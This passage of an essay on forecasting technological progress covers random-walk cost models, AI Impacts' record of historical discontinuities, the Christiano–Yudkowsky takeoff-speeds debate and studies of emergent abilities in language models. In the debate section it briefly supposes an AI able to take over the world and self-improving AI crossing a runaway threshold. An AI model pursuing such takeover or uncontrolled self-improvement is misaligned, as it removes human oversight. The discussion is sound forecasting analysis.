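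The choice of technologies makes the result look somewhat better than it should. Of the 66 suitable technologies in the database, Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 whose improvement was not statistically significant over the whole record, including nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. A forecaster at the time couldn't have known which technologies to leave out. The test therefore supports extending the trend of a technology that keeps improving, but it is weaker evidence about whether a given technology will keep improving.

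Farmer and Lafond estimated a drift of −0.10 and a σ of 0.15 for solar modules from 33 yearly changes up to 2013. They put the chance that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013 at about 5%. If each year's shock were independent, the same drift and σ would give about 1%. Their estimate is higher because it allows for good and bad years to cluster, which doesn't change the central forecast.

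### How many advances a year does the noise imply?

Farmer and Lafond's estimates also allow a rough check on the averaging argument. If a technology improved through N equal, independent advances a year, σ would be |μ|/√N, so N would be (μ/σ)².

| Technology | Drift of log cost, per year | σ | Implied number of equal advances a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | −0.50 | 0.24 | 4.3 |
| DRAM (computer memory) | −0.45 | 0.38 | 1.4 |
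| DNA sequencing | −0.84 | 0.83 | 1.0 |
| Solar modules | −0.10 | 0.15 | 0.4 |

These numbers are far below 100. The true numbers are probably higher, because some of the noise in prices comes from changes in demand and material costs. Even so, progress in these technologies was not smooth from year to year, and their trends look straight because the charts cover decades. At an implied 1.4 advances a year, progress in memory chips varies by about 85% from year to year, but by only 19% from one twenty-year period to the next.

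Farmer and Lafond also found that technologies with faster drift had larger shocks, and knew of no prior reason to expect this. In the averaging model, σ would grow with the square root of the drift if faster technologies had more advances of the same size, and in direct proportion to the drift if they had the same number of larger advances. The fitted exponent is 0.72, about midway between the 0.5 and 1 that these two cases imply. Faster technologies therefore seem to progress partly through larger advances, so rapid progress is not necessarily smooth.

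### The rate belongs to the drift

A random walk changes what "the rate of progress" means. Suppose log cost moves continuously instead of once a year, with the same yearly drift and variance and no correlation between shocks. Over an interval of Δ years it changes by μΔ, give or take σ√Δ. Dividing by Δ gives the measured rate:

μ ± σ/√Δ.

For solar modules, μ is a fall of 10 log points a year (a log point is roughly 1%). Measured over a decade, the rate is typically within 5 points a year of that. The spread is 15 points over a year and 108 over a week, so costs may be rising or falling rapidly in a typical week. As the interval shrinks towards zero, the spread grows without limit, and the path is continuous but has no derivative anywhere.

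The rate of progress is therefore the drift μ, a property of the process rather than of the path the technology happens to follow. Acceleration means a change in μ. We can't observe μ directly, and even 33 years of solar data give an estimate only to within about 5 points either way at 95% confidence, so one fast or slow month is hardly any evidence that μ has changed. The continuous version of the model also assumes that every shock is tiny over a short enough interval. Models with added jumps drop this assumption.

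### One S-curve after another

Progress in an individual technology often slows as it approaches a limit. The overall trend can continue if a new approach takes over as each old one fades, so that the S-curves add up to something close to a straight line. If each approach follows a logistic curve that takes ten years to go from 10% to 90% of its total gain, and all the gains are equal, then how steady the combined trend is depends on how often a new approach begins.

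| A new S-curve every | Slowest rate (% of average) | Fastest rate (% of average) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 99.5 | 100.5 |
| 10 years | 80 | 120 |
| 20 years | 21 | 220 |

With enough overlap, the separate parts can't be seen in the total. But in the table, new approaches arrive on schedule and bring equal gains by assumption, and that regularity is most of what needs explaining. Developers have more reason to look for a replacement once the current approach stalls, which helps with the timing, but a replacement may not exist. The total also doesn't have to be a straight line on a logarithmic chart. Farmer and Lafond cite studies in which computers improved faster than exponentially over long periods, and suggest that Moore's law may be a fair approximation only for about fifty years or less.

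Tankwa (2026), in *Interpreting diffusion curves in sociotechnical transitions*, treats S-curves as regularities in data, not as causes or universal laws, and warns that careless use of them makes a contested process look inevitable. The ceiling of an S-curve is particularly hard to foresee. Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026), in *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, forecast how widely people will adopt a technology, not how good it will become, using a method whose accuracy they tested. Their 90% interval for the world's solar output in 2050 still runs from 18 to 290 petawatt-hours a year, a factor of 16. A forecaster who extends an AI trend through several future S-curves is relying on approaches that nobody has invented yet, so their ceilings are even less certain.

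### Does someone always build a slightly worse version first?

Averaging and steady inputs explain why trends have been smooth, but not why transformative AI should arrive smoothly. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues on economic grounds that a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to work out than the technology itself, so someone will build the worse version first. He adds that a slightly worse version of an extremely powerful AI would already transform the world.

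The argument is based on profit. In a passage that Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) later debated, Christiano imagines a developer raising enough money to train an AI that could take over the world. Six months earlier, someone could have trained an AI that could radically transform the world for half that money and made absurd profits for half a year, so surely someone would have. Christiano therefore expects world output to double over some four-year period, which takes growth of about 19% a year, before it first doubles in a single year. He estimated growth in 2021 at 3–4% a year. He isn't certain, and according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* he still gives a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

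Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to argue that advanced AI could destroy humanity, thinks that similar technologies do not necessarily have similar impacts. For example, nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. AlphaGo, a program by the company DeepMind that beat the best human Go players, broke the trend in Go even though, in Yudkowsky's view, it added little to existing AI techniques.

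Christiano replied that Go programs had been cheap to improve because so little money had gone into them. Individual programmers had written the best ones until a large laboratory took up the problem. He estimated that the jump equalled a few years of progress and expected a chart of playing strength against time or spending to look unremarkable, though he admitted that he didn't know the history in much detail. In a follow-up conversation with Cotra and Yudkowsky, he still thought Yudkowsky was overestimating the jump. Even if he was right about Go, his argument makes smooth progress depend on heavy earlier spending, so it defends the forecast for transformative AI only if developers have already spent heavily on the approach that produces it.

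Yudkowsky doubts that investment will build up gradually in the approach that leads to transformative AI. He borrows the investor Peter Thiel's idea of a "secret", something people could find out but few believe in, and argues that important inventions often come from areas where hardly anyone was investing. The Wright brothers' aeroplane accounted for a tiny part of spending on transport, and the first atomic pile for a tiny part of spending on military research. Someone might likewise spend a billion dollars on the approach that leads to transformative AI before anyone else has spent a hundred million on it, however much money is going into AI as a whole.

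Christiano said his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if research spending jumped from $100 billion in total to $1 trillion in a single year. Yudkowsky conceded that progress might come from many small innovations adding up in a crowded field, as in chip-making, though he thinks this is unusual for major inventions and expects the outcome to be abrupt and fatal anyway. Observers can therefore partly check the disagreement about spending as the money comes in, but it is much harder to check whether the money is going to the right approach.

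Yudkowsky's favourite example is the human species. Chimpanzees, he argues, have nearly all of our brain machinery but far less than a tenth of our effect on the world. Christiano replies that progress is steadiest on whatever people are trying to improve, and that AI developers are selecting for usefulness while evolution never was. This weakens the analogy considerably, but it doesn't refute Yudkowsky's narrower point that a small change to a brain can produce a very general intelligence, so AI developers might come across a similar change.

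He also argues that a smooth change in a cause can produce an abrupt change in its effect. In a nuclear reactor, each neutron produces k new ones on average. After 10,000 generations, a burst of neutrons shrinks to less than a ten-thousandth of its original size if k is 0.999, but grows about 22,000-fold if k is 1.001. Self-improving AI might cross a similar threshold. Christiano accepts that AI will feed back into AI research, but expects the feedback to start slowly. AI might first double the speed of the whole field, then double it again after six months, and again after three more. If a system could explode in power within a day, he argues, an earlier one could have done so within a month, and would have done so years before. He concedes that a sudden takeoff is very likely if people can't or won't use AI to speed up AI research, and then one day start.

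In terms of the averaging argument, Christiano expects many advances of modest size, while Yudkowsky expects one that is far larger than the rest or pushes a process past a threshold. A smooth record does little to decide between them. Yudkowsky remarked that both of them would forecast the near future by extending straight lines. If enormous advances come once in fifty years on average, there is an 82% chance that a given decade will contain none, so ten smooth years are only about 1.2 times as likely if such advances never happen as they are if Yudkowsky is right. Christiano therefore asked for precedents, arguing that if prototypes can go straight from doing nothing to changing the world, some other technology ought to have done it already.

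## How often has technology jumped ahead of its trend?

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, began collecting such precedents in 2015. It looked for discontinuities, meaning single advances that put some measure of technology far ahead of its past trend, and measured each one in years of progress at the earlier rate. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020) covers technologies from pyramids to superconductors. Ten events each brought more than a century of progress at once. Katja Grace, one of the investigators, concludes in *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020) that such jumps are more common than Grace had thought, though still not that common.

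### Turning a jump into years

The search began with about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped ahead of their trends. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the suggestions came from questions on Facebook and Quora, a public bounty and image searches for abrupt graphs, among other sources. The investigators then looked for data on measures that each advance should have affected. For the cotton gin, which removes seeds from cotton, they used the pounds of cotton ginned per person per day. They left out measures that would jump for trivial reasons, such as the number of live fish in Times Square. About fifty suggestions remain unexamined or unfinished. The results cover 37 trends, or 38 in the project's own statistics.

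At each new data point, a researcher judged what the trend had been until then. The researcher assumed a straight line or an exponential unless the data clearly followed some other curve, and took the average rate, r, between the first and last points of a chosen period. If the record had moved to a faster rate, the researcher started a new trend, but only from the third point, so that one surprising advance did not reset expectations. For a linear trend, the size of a discontinuity is

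(new record − old record) / r − years since the old record.

For an exponential trend with growth rate g, the first term becomes ln(new record / old record) / g. The formula subtracts the years that have passed, so a technology that stands still for a century and then catches up to its trend all at once has no discontinuity.

The George Washington Bridge, which opened between New York and New Jersey in 1931, has a main span of 3,501 feet. The world's longest span had grown from 577 feet in 1826 to 1,850 feet in 1929, an average of 12.4 feet a year. The new bridge added 1,651 feet, or 134 years of progress at that rate. Subtracting the two years since the previous record gives the 132-year discontinuity listed in AI Impacts' *Historic trends in bridge span length*. The other rows of this table apply the same formula to other readings of the same record.

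| Assumed earlier trend | Rate | Size of the jump |
|---|---|---|
| Linear since 1826 | 12.4 feet a year | 132 years |
| Linear since 1869 | 9.8 feet a year | 166 years |
| Exponential since 1826 | 1.1% a year | 54 years |
| Exponential since 1869 | 0.6% a year | 98 years |

All four rows show a big jump, but it exceeds a century only in the linear ones. AI Impacts concedes that the record is close to neither a line nor an exponential, which makes the earlier trend hard to choose. A jump also changes the trend used to measure the next one. Including the new span raised the average rate since 1826 to 27.8 feet a year, so the Golden Gate Bridge, 699 feet longer and six years later, counts as a 19-year discontinuity rather than the 51 years it would have been at the old rate.

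The formula also picks up unremarkable advances. The Washington Monument, finished in 1884, was only about 9 metres taller than the record from 1311, but record heights had grown so slowly since 10,000 BC that it counts as a jump of more than a century. The investigators therefore judged case by case whether the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to fall well outside any plausible continuation, and called the cases that passed "robust". Only 14 of the 39 discontinuities of at least a century passed, so the results depend heavily on this judgement.

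### The ten largest events

AI Impacts found 88 discontinuities of more than ten years. They came from 63 events, some of which caused discontinuities in several trends at once. Ten of the events caused robust discontinuities of more than a century.

| Event | Year | Measure | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BC | Height of structures | about 8,500 |
| SS *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Size of ships | about 400 |
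| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message | about 2,100 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message | about 1,300 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Bridge span | 132 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive power by weight | about 7,000 |
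| Intercontinental ballistic missile | 1957 | Speed of a military payload | about 500 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇ | 1987 | Warmest superconducting temperature | 140 |

Five more events caused robust discontinuities of ten to a hundred years: the warship HMS *Warrior*, the Eiffel Tower, the Fairey Delta 2 aircraft, pellets shot into space in 1957, and the Burj Khalifa skyscraper. The other 48 were smaller or less robust.

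Transatlantic flight is a jump that grew out of gradual progress. In 1903 the Wright brothers' first aeroplane had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the record-holding ocean liner in 1909. If it could have crossed the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend. But aeroplanes could fly only a few hundred feet at first, and by the time they could fly the roughly 1,600 miles needed, they were about four times as fast as the liners. The missile followed the same pattern, since anything that crosses an ocean unpowered for most of the way has to travel at roughly 7,000 knots. Grace points out that someone following the speed of rockets could have predicted that jump, but not someone following only the record for crossing the Atlantic.

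Nuclear weapons are the clearest case of a jump due to a new physical principle, but even here the size of the jump in years depends on the assumed curve. Explosives improved from half the strength of TNT around the year 800 to 1.85 times its strength in 1942, and early nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT. That jump equals 7,000 years of earlier progress if the trend was exponential, or 3.8 million years if it was linear. AI Impacts found no clear progress in the cost-effectiveness of explosives, though the evidence is weak.

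The *Great Eastern* needed no such breakthrough. The ship seems to have weighed about five times as much as any before it, and as far as Grace can tell, the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel built it because he thought it would be good. The estimate of 400 years uses British warships as a stand-in for all ships and assumes exponential growth. But those warships had been growing along a hyperbolic curve, which is faster than exponential and would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s. Measured against that curve, the jump is only 11 or 13 years, and it could hardly have been larger, because the curve reaches infinity about that many years later. The ship lost money for years, and by many measures nobody built a larger one for about four decades.

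AlexNet, an image-recognition program that helped to start the current era of AI, seems to have been ahead of its trend by less than the ten-year threshold. In the first two years of the ImageNet contest, 2010 and 2011, every entrant mislabelled at least 25% of the images. In 2012 AlexNet mislabelled 16.4%. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts this improvement at three years of progress if one tracks the error rate, four using its logarithm, and six using its reciprocal. Two earlier contests are barely enough to establish a trend, so the result is better evidence that AlexNet fell short of the threshold than that it was three or six years ahead.

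### What the large jumps had in common

Jumps were much more common in some kinds of measure than in others. AI Impacts distinguished measures of a product's features, such as the size of a ship, from measures of its performance, such as how much cotton a gin can clean. Performance measures are closer to what the product is for.

| Kind of measure | Trends | Discontinuities per trend | Large discontinuities per trend |
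|---|---|---|---|
| Product features | 16 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Technical features, such as light intensity | 8 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Product performance | 6 | 0.3 | 0 |

The obvious explanation is that a builder who cares enough can push one feature a long way by giving up others. The Paris Gun fired shells about 26 miles high, roughly two and a half times the 1914 record, but it had a small payload and was only accurate enough to hit a target the size of a city. Germany built it to frighten Parisians, not to reach a record altitude. A similar gun might have been feasible for some time before anyone thought it worth building. This makes the contrast between features and performance plausible, though six performance trends is a small sample.

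Grace also noticed that four of the ten largest events came from three trends, all measuring the speed of crossing the Atlantic. All ten trends that sometimes looked linear and sometimes exponential had discontinuities, while the twenty that kept a consistent shape were about half as likely to have one. An established, regular trend is therefore some evidence against a future jump, although a jump also makes a trend less likely to look regular.

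### What happened to the rate afterwards

Faster progress often followed a jump. By Grace's rough count, 15 of the 38 trends had a sharp change in growth rate, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a discontinuity. The highest superconducting temperature rose by 0.41 kelvin a year before 1987 and by 5.7 kelvin a year afterwards. Grace suggests expecting a greater chance of further fast progress after a jump, but describes this as a quick observation that needs checking.

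Part of the association comes from the method. Suppose a record rises by 1 unit a year and then, without any jump, starts to rise by 30 units a year. If researchers have a data point for every year, the first fast year counts as 30 years of progress in one, a 29-year discontinuity. If they have a data point only every five years, the same change counts as a 145-year discontinuity. When progress becomes k times as fast and the data points are Δ years apart, the change in slope alone produces a discontinuity of (k − 1)Δ years.

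A change of slope accounts for only about 13 of the 140 years by which the superconductor jumped ahead of its trend, because the rate became about 14 times as fast and the points were a year apart. It could account for much more in older records, where the points are decades apart.

Korzekwa (2022), in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, suggests that progress may be faster after a real advance because the first version is usually terrible, which leaves many easy improvements. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, and a ship would have been faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. Telecommunications performance doubled every six years before optical fibre and every two years after it. Korzekwa names computer hardware as an obvious exception because its progress stayed smooth through major changes in the underlying technology.

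Korzekwa was also often surprised to find that rapid progress just before a famous advance shrank or eliminated the calculated jump. For example, doctors already had a syphilis drug nicknamed the "magic bullet" before penicillin, and penicillin caused no discontinuity in American syphilis deaths. Korzekwa offers the article's four patterns as impressions from a biased sample, and estimates a roughly 50% chance that at least one is mostly wrong.

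Some jumps led nowhere. After the Egyptians had built their tallest pyramid, nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.

### Does the record carry over to AI?

The most serious problem is selection, because the researchers went looking for jumps. Of their 38 trends, 12 (32%) had at least one jump that was both large and robust. AI Impacts says this share can serve only as a loose upper bound for similar trends. The bound is loose partly because the researchers did not study every trend over its whole history, so they may have missed some jumps.

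The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid this bias in *A prior for technological discontinuities* by taking fifty technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors had no particular interest in jumps. Sempere briefly researched each one and judged that 12 of them, or 24%, had a big discontinuity at some point. If we assume that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, four remain, or 8%. One of AI Impacts' investigators replied that the group had studied eight of Sempere's technologies and found large, robust jumps in three, which fits the assumption fairly well. The investigator added that many of the fifty are whole fields, such as robotics. A field contains many separate trends, so the share of single trends that jump is probably lower.

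Sempere's method replaces one bias with another because it relies on one person's quick judgements. The list includes the transistor as a possible big discontinuity because of the MOSFET, the type of transistor used in integrated circuits. A reader commenting on *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism* objected that the amount of computation a dollar could buy kept growing at practically the same rate when engineers invented the MOSFET in 1959.

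Sparse early data make some jumps look enormous. Two cotton gins, from 1747 and 1788, each appear to represent more than a thousand years of progress, but AI Impacts thinks that ignorance of earlier machines could easily explain this. The robustness test removes these cases but keeps the Pyramid of Djoser, although the trend before it is just a rise from 5 to 13 metres over thousands of years, and Grace has doubts about the 13-metre figure. Grace would not be surprised if more work changed one or two of the ten largest events, but would be surprised if the list gained or lost more than three.

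Effort matters most for AI, because developers already spend so much on it. Christiano's argument implies that jumps should be rarer where people have been trying hard to improve what is being measured. Grace lists this as an open question. The contrast between features and performance supports Christiano's argument, but only indirectly, because nobody measured how much effort went into each trend beforehand. In at least one of the ten events, effort itself rose sharply. The Manhattan Project, which built the first nuclear weapons, cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before.

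Only two of the trends, image recognition and the rating of the best chess program, concern AI directly, and neither had a substantial discontinuity. The chess trend is so smooth that a point four years ahead of it in 2008 stands out. Two trends are too few to show that AI progresses more smoothly than other technologies.

The study also excludes measures that start from zero, because the first machine of any new kind would count as an infinite jump in the number of such machines and make the statistics meaningless. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* answers that an important new ability should also cause a jump in some broader measure with a longer history, such as the ability to turn resources into profit. This is a good answer if someone has been tracking the broader measure, but many of the tests for recent AI systems are only a few years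 old.

### The chance of a jump in one decade

Each trend had an average of 0.001 large, robust discontinuities a year. If these arrive at random at that rate, the chance of a trend having at least one in a given decade is 1 − e^(−0.01), or about 1%.

That average includes some long, empty records, so the modern rate may be higher. Of the 14 large, robust discontinuities, the Pyramid of Djoser accounts for three, in overlapping measures of height, and the other 11 came after 1800. If the 38 trends have an average of 100 years of usable data since then, that makes 11 jumps in 3,800 years of records, or about 3% a decade. With an average of 200 years, the rate is 1.4%. A reasonable estimate is therefore 1–3% a decade for a trend already suspected of jumping, and probably less for other trends. Sempere gives about a 10% chance that a technology ever has such a jump, and 1% a year if it does.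 Together, these figures also come to roughly 1% a decade.

Counting by data points gives a very different answer. About 1.4% of new points in the study were large, robust discontinuities. The ECI record has recently been broken about seven times a year, so applying that percentage to each new record would imply a 62% chance of a century-sized jump within ten years. This is absurd, because many of the study's trends had years or decades between points, so far more could change from one point to the next. But the study doesn't establish that calendar years are the right unit either, since some fields move much faster than others.

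A low chance of a jump per decade is also compatible with a much higher chance that a given milestone arrives in one. Suppose a technology gains one unit a year for 860 years and another 140 units in a single jump. The rate of jumps is about 1.2% a decade, but the jump covers 14% of the 1,000 units, so a milestone placed at random along the scale has a 14% chance of falling inside it. This matches Grace's report that, on average, large, robust discontinuities accounted for 14% of the total progress in a trend. Selection inflates this figure too, but it is more relevant than the 1% chance per decade to a forecaster who cares how a particular milestone will arrive.

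All these estimates concern one measure at a time. A reader commenting on *A prior for technological discontinuities* argued that a jump on any strategically important dimension would matter, and an AI model could follow the trend on one measure while jumping ahead in writing code. If a field had twenty important measures, each with an independent 1% chance of jumping within a decade, the chance of at least one jump in that time would be 18%. Real measures of AI tend to rise together, which lowers that number, but the study can't be used to estimate by how much.

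The biggest problem with applying the base rate to AI is that it measures discontinuities in years of progress. If AI's time horizon doubles every four months, a ten-year discontinuity, the smallest that AI Impacts counts, would take 30 doublings, a billionfold increase. A model with a horizon 64 times as long as its predecessor's would be only two years ahead of the trend. Another commenter on Sempere's post calculated that a secret project spending 10,000 times as much on an AI model as existing projects did would be slightly under four years ahead, given how fast computing for AI was then growing.

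The study would not count either event, though both would astonish the field. Its base rate helps estimate the frequency of jumps worth decades or centuries of progress, but not of jumps worth one to four years, which could upset an AI forecast just as badly. To estimate those, a forecaster would need to know how the sizes of ordinary steps are distributed, including the small ones, which Grace lists as an open question.

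## Do AI abilities appear suddenly as models are scaled up?

AI developers can look for small jumps without relying on history, because they train the same kind of model at many sizes and can compare the results. The results seem to conflict. A language model's average error falls smoothly as its scale increases, but researchers have repeatedly seen individual abilities appear suddenly, with almost no sign of them in smaller models.

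### Scaling laws

A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a large body of text. If it gives probability p to the token that comes next, its error on that token is −ln p. The error is 0 when the model is certain and correct, and 0.69 when p is one half. The loss is the average of this error over many tokens.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls as a power law in the number of parameters N (the numbers that training adjusts), in the amount of training text and in the computation used for training. For parameters, the law is

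L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076,

where N_c is a constant. Doubling the parameters cuts the loss by 5%, whether the model starts with a million or a billion of them, provided that it has enough text and training.

Loss can't fall to zero, because nobody could predict every word of a text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, therefore used a formula with a floor:

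L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the unpredictability of the text itself. The term in N is the loss added by the model's finite size, and the term in D is the loss added by training on a finite number of tokens. Training takes about 6ND operations, so with a fixed amount of computation, C, a developer can train a larger model only on less text. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated from their own training runs that α is about 0.34 and β about 0.28. At the best trade-off between model size and text, both terms fall in proportion to C^(−αβ/(α+β)), or about C^(−0.15). A hundredfold increase in computation therefore roughly halves the part of the loss above E.

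A scaling law can fit its data well and still lead to poor recommendations. For ten times the computation, Kaplan and colleagues recommended a model 5.5 times as large and 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both by a factor of about 3.2. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with the same computation as Gopher, a model with four times as many parameters, and Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tasks. Kaplan and colleagues had used one training schedule for every run, which made short runs perform worse than they could have.

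The laws also apply only to well-trained models. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trained models with as few as 4 million parameters and varied settings such as the learning rate. They couldn't find a reliable law when they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, but they found an accurate one when they tried 256.

With that care, loss is very predictable. A newer formula in *Skaling* (2026), fitted to cheap training runs, predicted the loss of 112 expensive ones with an average error of 0.6%. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula had 3.9 times the error, and *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that their formula becomes less accurate the further it extrapolates.

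But loss is an average over all tokens, so it can barely change even when a model gets much better at a particular task. Suppose that one token in 10,000 is a digit in the answer to a sum. A model that guesses randomly among the ten digits has a loss of ln 10, or about 2.3, on each of these tokens, and a model that has mastered arithmetic has a loss near zero. Mastering arithmetic would therefore lower the average loss by about 0.00023. The average loss might be around 2, so the change would be too small to see on a chart.

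### Abilities that seemed to come from nowhere

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of cases in which larger models had an ability that small models lacked. They called these abilities emergent and argued that they could not be predicted by extrapolating from small models. On a test of simple arithmetic, such as adding three-digit numbers, the scores of OpenAI's GPT-3 models stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training computation, then rose sharply at about 2 × 10²² operations. The scores of Google's LaMDA models followed the same pattern, rising at about 10²³. On MMLU, the collection of exam questions, models trained with about 10²² operations did no better than guessing, while models trained with 3–5 × 10²³ did much better.

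Experts had already misjudged one case. Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM, a much larger model of broadly the same design, later did better than chance.

Wei and colleagues didn't think each ability appeared at a fixed scale, since better training data could lower it. They also considered whether the scoring might make abilities seem to appear suddenly. On six of the tasks, the models' error on the correct answer was already falling while their scores were still at chance, but this didn't let them predict the scale at which the scores would rise sharply.

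### All-or-nothing scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that abilities seem to appear suddenly mainly because of how they are scored. If a task has ten independent steps and a model gets each one right with probability p, its chance of getting all ten right is p¹⁰.

| Chance of getting a step right (p) | Average number of steps right | Chance of getting all ten right |
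|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.6 | 6 | 0.6% |
| 0.7 | 7 | 2.8% |
| 0.8 | 8 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 90% |

On a test with ten-step questions and no partial credit, a model that gets each step right independently with probability p answers a question correctly with probability p^10. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.7 gets two more steps right per question on average, but the score rises only from 0.1% to 3%. Raising p from 0.8 to 0.95 adds only a step and a half, yet the score rises from 11% to 60%. Small tests make the change look even more abrupt, because a model with p = 0.6 will more likely than not score zero on 100 questions.

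Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted how many digits were wrong instead of requiring a perfect answer, performance improved smoothly with model size. When they kept the strict scoring but used many more questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. They also looked at claims of emergence on BIG-Bench, a suite of over 200 tests, and found that more than 92% involved one of two all-or-nothing metrics. One requires an exact match with the right answer. The other gives a point on a multiple-choice question only if the model gives the right option the highest probability, so raising that probability from 49% to 51% on a question with two options changes the score from 0 to 1. They also produced "emergent" abilities in image-processing networks by choosing a strict enough metric.

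This explains why the curve bends, but scoring alone can't make it steep. To go from 11% to 60% in the table, the error per step, −ln p, must fall by a factor of about 4.35. If it fell as slowly as the removable part of the loss, in proportion to C^(−0.15), that would take about 18,000 times as much computation, and the rise would be gradual. If it fell in proportion to C^(−0.5), it would take only 19 times as much. So how abrupt the rise is depends on how fast the error falls on the particular task, which may be much faster than the average over all text.

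The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) asks whether an ability still counts as emergent if it looks sudden on a strict metric but gradual on a finer one. Both metrics are useful for forecasting. A program that fails because of one wrong line is useless, so the milestone being forecast may well be all-or-nothing. But a forecaster who tracks the finer metric can anticipate that milestone long before the strict score changes.

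### Changes that survive a change of metric

Performance on some tasks stays flat and then improves, even when measured with finer metrics. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained over 30 models on the same text and compared their scores on 12 tasks with their loss instead of their size. On eight tasks, performance improved steadily from the start. On the other four, which were exam questions and mathematical word problems in English and Chinese, models of every size scored at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve.

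For the exam questions, the probability given to the right answer showed the same threshold, so strict scoring can't be the whole explanation. But another continuous measure, the Brier score, improved before the threshold. Du and colleagues reply that a better Brier score doesn't always mean better performance, and a model can indeed improve its score just by being less confident in wrong answers. Performance rose gradually after the threshold, so the curve bends sharply there rather than jumping.

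Thresholds in loss also help explain why large models acquire abilities first. In *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025), larger models learned to recall earlier sequences after fewer training examples, but models of all sizes did so at about the same loss. However, loss does not always match ability. Lourie, Cho and colleagues rely on evidence that the match holds if the training text stays the same, while *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites a study in which models with nearly identical loss differed substantially in ability. A scaling law can also predict when a model will reach a loss of 2.2 without indicating that an ability will emerge at that loss.

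Abilities can also appear abruptly during training. In grokking, a network fits its training examples while doing no better than chance on new ones, and much later learns to handle the new ones too. The timing can still be fairly predictable. In *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026), the time to grok typically varied by only about 8% between repeated runs with different random starting values. Near the boundary between settings that lead to grokking and settings that don't, whether a run grokked at all within the time allowed could depend on chance. A formula was also used to predict the timing for settings it had not been fitted to. Half of its predictions were within a factor of about 1.5, but one in ten was off by a factor of 2.5 or more.

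### The same recipe with different luck

Most scaling charts show one training run at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models at each size, changing only the random seed, which sets the model's starting values and the order of its training examples. They trained the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers.

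At many model sizes, the runs fell into two groups, one that mostly solved the longer sums and one that mostly failed. As model size increased, the most common result jumped from failure to success, while the share of successful runs rose gradually. Some random seeds therefore gave a smooth scaling curve and others an abrupt one.

Suppose a researcher trains one model at each of four increasing sizes, and the chance of success is 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% respectively. A chart of the results will show at least one sudden change unless all four models fail or all four succeed. There is a 39% chance that a larger model will fail where a smaller one succeeded. Someone who saw only the chart might conclude that the ability had emerged at a particular size, or that scaling had made the model worse, even though the chance of success rose by 20 percentage points each time.

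Zhao and colleagues partly reset Qwen2.5 language models and retrained 80 copies on news text mixed with exam questions from MMLU. With 10% exam questions, the copies with 0.5 billion parameters split into a group that scored near zero and a group that scored at least 25%, the level of guessing. The split remained under a finer metric, the error on the right answer, although the distribution of the copies' training losses had a single smooth hump. All the copies with 1.5 billion parameters scored around 25% or higher. The low-scoring group had failed to learn the multiple-choice format, so the experiment concerns a rather modest skill. It also retrained parts of existing models rather than training models from scratch.

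In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined complete training runs of the Pythia models, which come in several sizes with ten seeds each. They tested whether each model could continue a repeated sequence. The ability appeared abruptly, but at different times for different seeds. All ten models with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million learned it, while some smaller models never did.

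They also traced the change to attention, the part of a transformer that determines which earlier tokens the model uses for its next prediction. The ability appeared when useful attention patterns formed, and copying a few of these patterns into the version of the model saved just before the change recovered most of the improvement. The change was therefore not a product of the scoring.

A model can learn individual things suddenly while its overall loss falls smoothly, just as separate inventions can add up to a smooth trend. When Baherwani and colleagues trained a model on an artificial task with only 16 outputs to learn, its loss fell in visible steps. A language model learns a vast number of things at different times, so the steps average out.

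### How well does scale predict task scores?

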